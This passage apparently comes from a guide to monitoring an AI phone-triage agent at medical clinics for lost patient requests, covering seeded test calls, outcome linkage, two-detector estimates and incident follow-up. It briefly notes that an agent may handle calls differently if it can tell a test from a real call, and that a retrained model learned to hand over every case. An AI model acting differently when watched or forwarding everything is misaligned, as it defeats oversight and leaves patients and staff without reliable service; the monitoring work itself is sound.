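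Even a small share of false alarms can distort an estimate of rare events. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless requests as drops, they will report about three drops in a sample of 300 that contains none. A second professional should check every apparent drop. Reviewers can also overlook real drops. If they notice only 80% of them and find none in 300 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.25%, or 100 drops a week. The clinic can measure how many drops reviewers notice by including some old cases whose answers it already knows. The same cases would show whether a new reviewer is stricter than the last one, which could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the agent.

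### Sending test requests through the live system

A clinic can check the entire path a request takes, including whether a human responds in time, by calling its own ordinary number with a test request. One test order for each location on the VA's menu would probably have exposed the unknown queue before any patient depended on it.

The test requests should resemble those agents are most likely to lose. The clinic can record the same request in several accents, with slurred speech, on a poor line or from someone with limited English. It can also vary the wording, so that one caller says "I have chest pain" and another says he has had to sit down on the stairs since yesterday and supposes he is getting old. As in the Dutch test calls, some pairs of calls should differ in a single fact, which the callers reveal only if the agent asks.

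A handful of tests can't establish a low failure rate. If 20 tests all arrive, the true failure rate for such calls could still be as high as about 14%. Twenty successful tests a week for 13 weeks would lower that limit to about 1.2%. This assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the calls the clinic wants to check, which they won't be in practice because somebody has to invent them.

Tests can also harm real patients if they take up a nurse's time or the last appointment of the day. The clinic can reduce this risk in several ways:

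- It tells staff that tests happen, but not when, and gives the duty manager a list.
- It uses fictional patient records and cancels any appointment immediately.
- The tester reveals the test as soon as a member of staff accepts the request.
- It runs most tests at quiet times and only a few at busy ones, when losses may be more likely.
- It never lets a test reach the ambulance service.

The agent shouldn't be able to tell a test from a real call. If the fictional patient in a test call is named "Test Patient", the agent may handle the call differently, and the clinic's software may leave the record out of the usual queue.

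### Checking what happened to callers later

The clinic can also look for signs that a closed request remained unresolved, using a program that matches closed requests to later events, such as another call within a week, a visit to the front desk or a trip to an emergency department within 48 hours. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* (Vainio, Soininen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 57 papers and lists later use of healthcare, hospitalization and emergency visits among the measures researchers use. The English linkage study did this kind of matching for nearly 100,000 calls. A single clinic might start with repeat calls, which are already in its phone records, and letters from local hospitals.

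A professional then reads the matched requests, because a later call or visit may be unrelated to the request. An unusually high number of matches can also be a warning. If about 80 of the 8,000 callers normally go to an emergency department within two days, the number would rarely exceed 100 by chance, so a week with 120 needs an explanation.

Sometimes the warning sign is that an expected event doesn't happen. Vainio and colleagues cite a study in which only 66.5% of patients followed telephone advice to go to an emergency department. If an agent gives this advice and no visit follows, a nurse can call to ask whether the patient is all right. This check would have given the surgery in South Yorkshire a reason to contact the patient who hung up after the system directed her to A&E.

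Linking requests to later hospital records misses people who gave up, because they leave no later event to match. Doctors make a related mistake when they assume that a diagnosis was right because the patient hasn't called back, according to *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients*. To find people the records miss, a clinic can phone a few callers from the random sample and ask whether they got what they needed. Hospital records may also arrive weeks late, so linking them is more useful for finding recurring faults than for helping a patient in time.

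### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Two methods that find some of the same drops can give a rough estimate of how many neither found. Suppose a search of transcripts finds 40 drops and a check of later events finds 30, with 12 in common. Reviewers have confirmed them all. The second method found 12 of the first method's 40 drops, or 30%. If the two work independently, the second method should also have found about 30% of all drops, so the total is

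40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together, the methods found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different drops, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody has seen.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from the animals they have caught and marked. In legal document review, *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to decide when reviewers have found enough relevant documents to stop. In simulations, a cautious version of the rule, based on the 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate, found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods and saved more work.

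Small changes in the overlap change the estimate considerably. With nine drops in common, the estimate would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. A more serious problem is that both methods may miss the same drops. Suppose there were another 60 drops involving callers who hung up before saying anything useful and never contacted anyone again. Neither method can find them, so the calculation still gives 100 when the true total is 160. More generally, if drops that are easy to find with one method are also easy to find with the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

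Two language models that read the same transcripts are therefore a poor pair. Methods that use different evidence are better, but they can still miss the same patients, because someone too ill or discouraged to speak clearly may also be less likely to call again. The error can go the other way, making the estimate too high, if each method looks at calls the other rarely covers. For example, if one mainly examines daytime calls and the other mainly night calls, they will find few of the same dropped requests.

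Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who referred to self-harm in a code of shapes and colors. When the user later mentioned only the symbols, a separate safety classifier wasn't triggered, but the chatbot recognized what they meant and gave crisis resources. Two detectors with different weaknesses can each catch cases the other misses, even when the clinic can't trust the estimate of what both missed.

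### Protecting patients' privacy

Callers may not expect a person to listen to a conversation they had with a machine, so the clinic should tell them that staff check some calls. The clinic's own professionals already handle confidential messages, so they are better suited to this work than employees of the company that sells the agent.

Reviewing calls only from people who consented protects privacy but can bias the results. Stamatis and colleagues included only users who had opted in to sharing data for research, and they acknowledge that these users may differ from others. The people an agent serves worst may be the least likely to reach the consent question.

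If every identifying detail were removed, the clinic couldn't help a patient whose request it had lost. The newborn screening reports use a compromise, identifying a flagged baby by a confidential code and the last four digits of the NHS number. Reviewers could work with a similar code while a manager at the clinic keeps the list that links codes to patients. The clinic also needs to set a date for deleting recordings, late enough that someone can still investigate a problem discovered after a few weeks.

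### One week's monitoring

With these methods, the group of clinics could plan its week as follows. The times are assumptions for illustration.

| Task | When | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the counts and follow up on gaps and expired timers | 15 minutes every day | 1¼ hours |
| Read 300 closed and 60 forwarded requests, mixed together, at 2 minutes each | 72 every day, from the day before | 12 hours |
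| Have a second professional check about 30 possible drops and disputed cases | Every day | 2 hours |
| Run 20 test requests at 5 minutes each | 4 every day | 1⅔ hours |
| Read about 60 closed requests that preceded a repeat call or emergency visit | Friday | 3 hours |

The total is about 20 hours, or half of one full-time job. The reviewers read every day because if they read only once a week, they could find a patient with chest pain six days too late. On Friday, a manager calculates the weighted drop rate, its range and the agent's sensitivity, and compares them with the figures from previous weeks.

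Twenty hours is a real expense for a clinic that bought an agent to save staff time, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running an agent. But it averages nine seconds per closed request, while reading all 8,000 would take about 267 hours. A small practice can read 75 requests a week and calculate its rate every four weeks. It should keep the daily comparison of counts and the timers, which take little work once they are running.

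The review workload also has to be manageable for staff. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians the conversations that an AI judge had flagged at least once in four attempts and that the safety classifier had not already caught. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the team required three flags out of four. If a clinic falls behind, a smaller random sample that staff read carefully is more useful than a large one that they skim.

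### What to do when a drop turns up

A professional should call the patient the same day, before anyone works out what went wrong. The clinic then saves the recording, the transcript, the agent's actions and the settings in use at the time, because the supplier may change the software.

Next, someone identifies which step failed and why. Jiang and colleagues separate mistakes by the model from faulty instructions, broken tools or routing, technical outages and errors by the inspectors. Where possible, they replay the case and change one part at a time. Retraining the model wouldn't help if the clinic's rules required it to send callers a link. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting online content, similarly divides misses into badly set thresholds, failures to detect what was there and unclear policies, because each needs a different fix.

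The same fault has probably affected other callers, so staff should search closed requests for similar wording, settings or call conditions, going back at least to the last system change. At the 49 minutes per order that the VA's review took, checking 100 earlier requests would take more than 80 hours. If requests are failing to arrive at all, the clinic should send every call to staff until it fixes the problem.

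After the repair, the clinic adds the lost request to its seeded tests, in several voices and wordings. It also has to draw a fresh random sample, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the cases used to design a fix can't also be used to confirm that it works. That sample should again include forwarded requests, since a repair can make the agent forward nearly everything. When Jiang and colleagues tried one common training method on a small set of corrected mistakes, the model learned to hand over immediately and passed only 15.1% of its simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method they chose.
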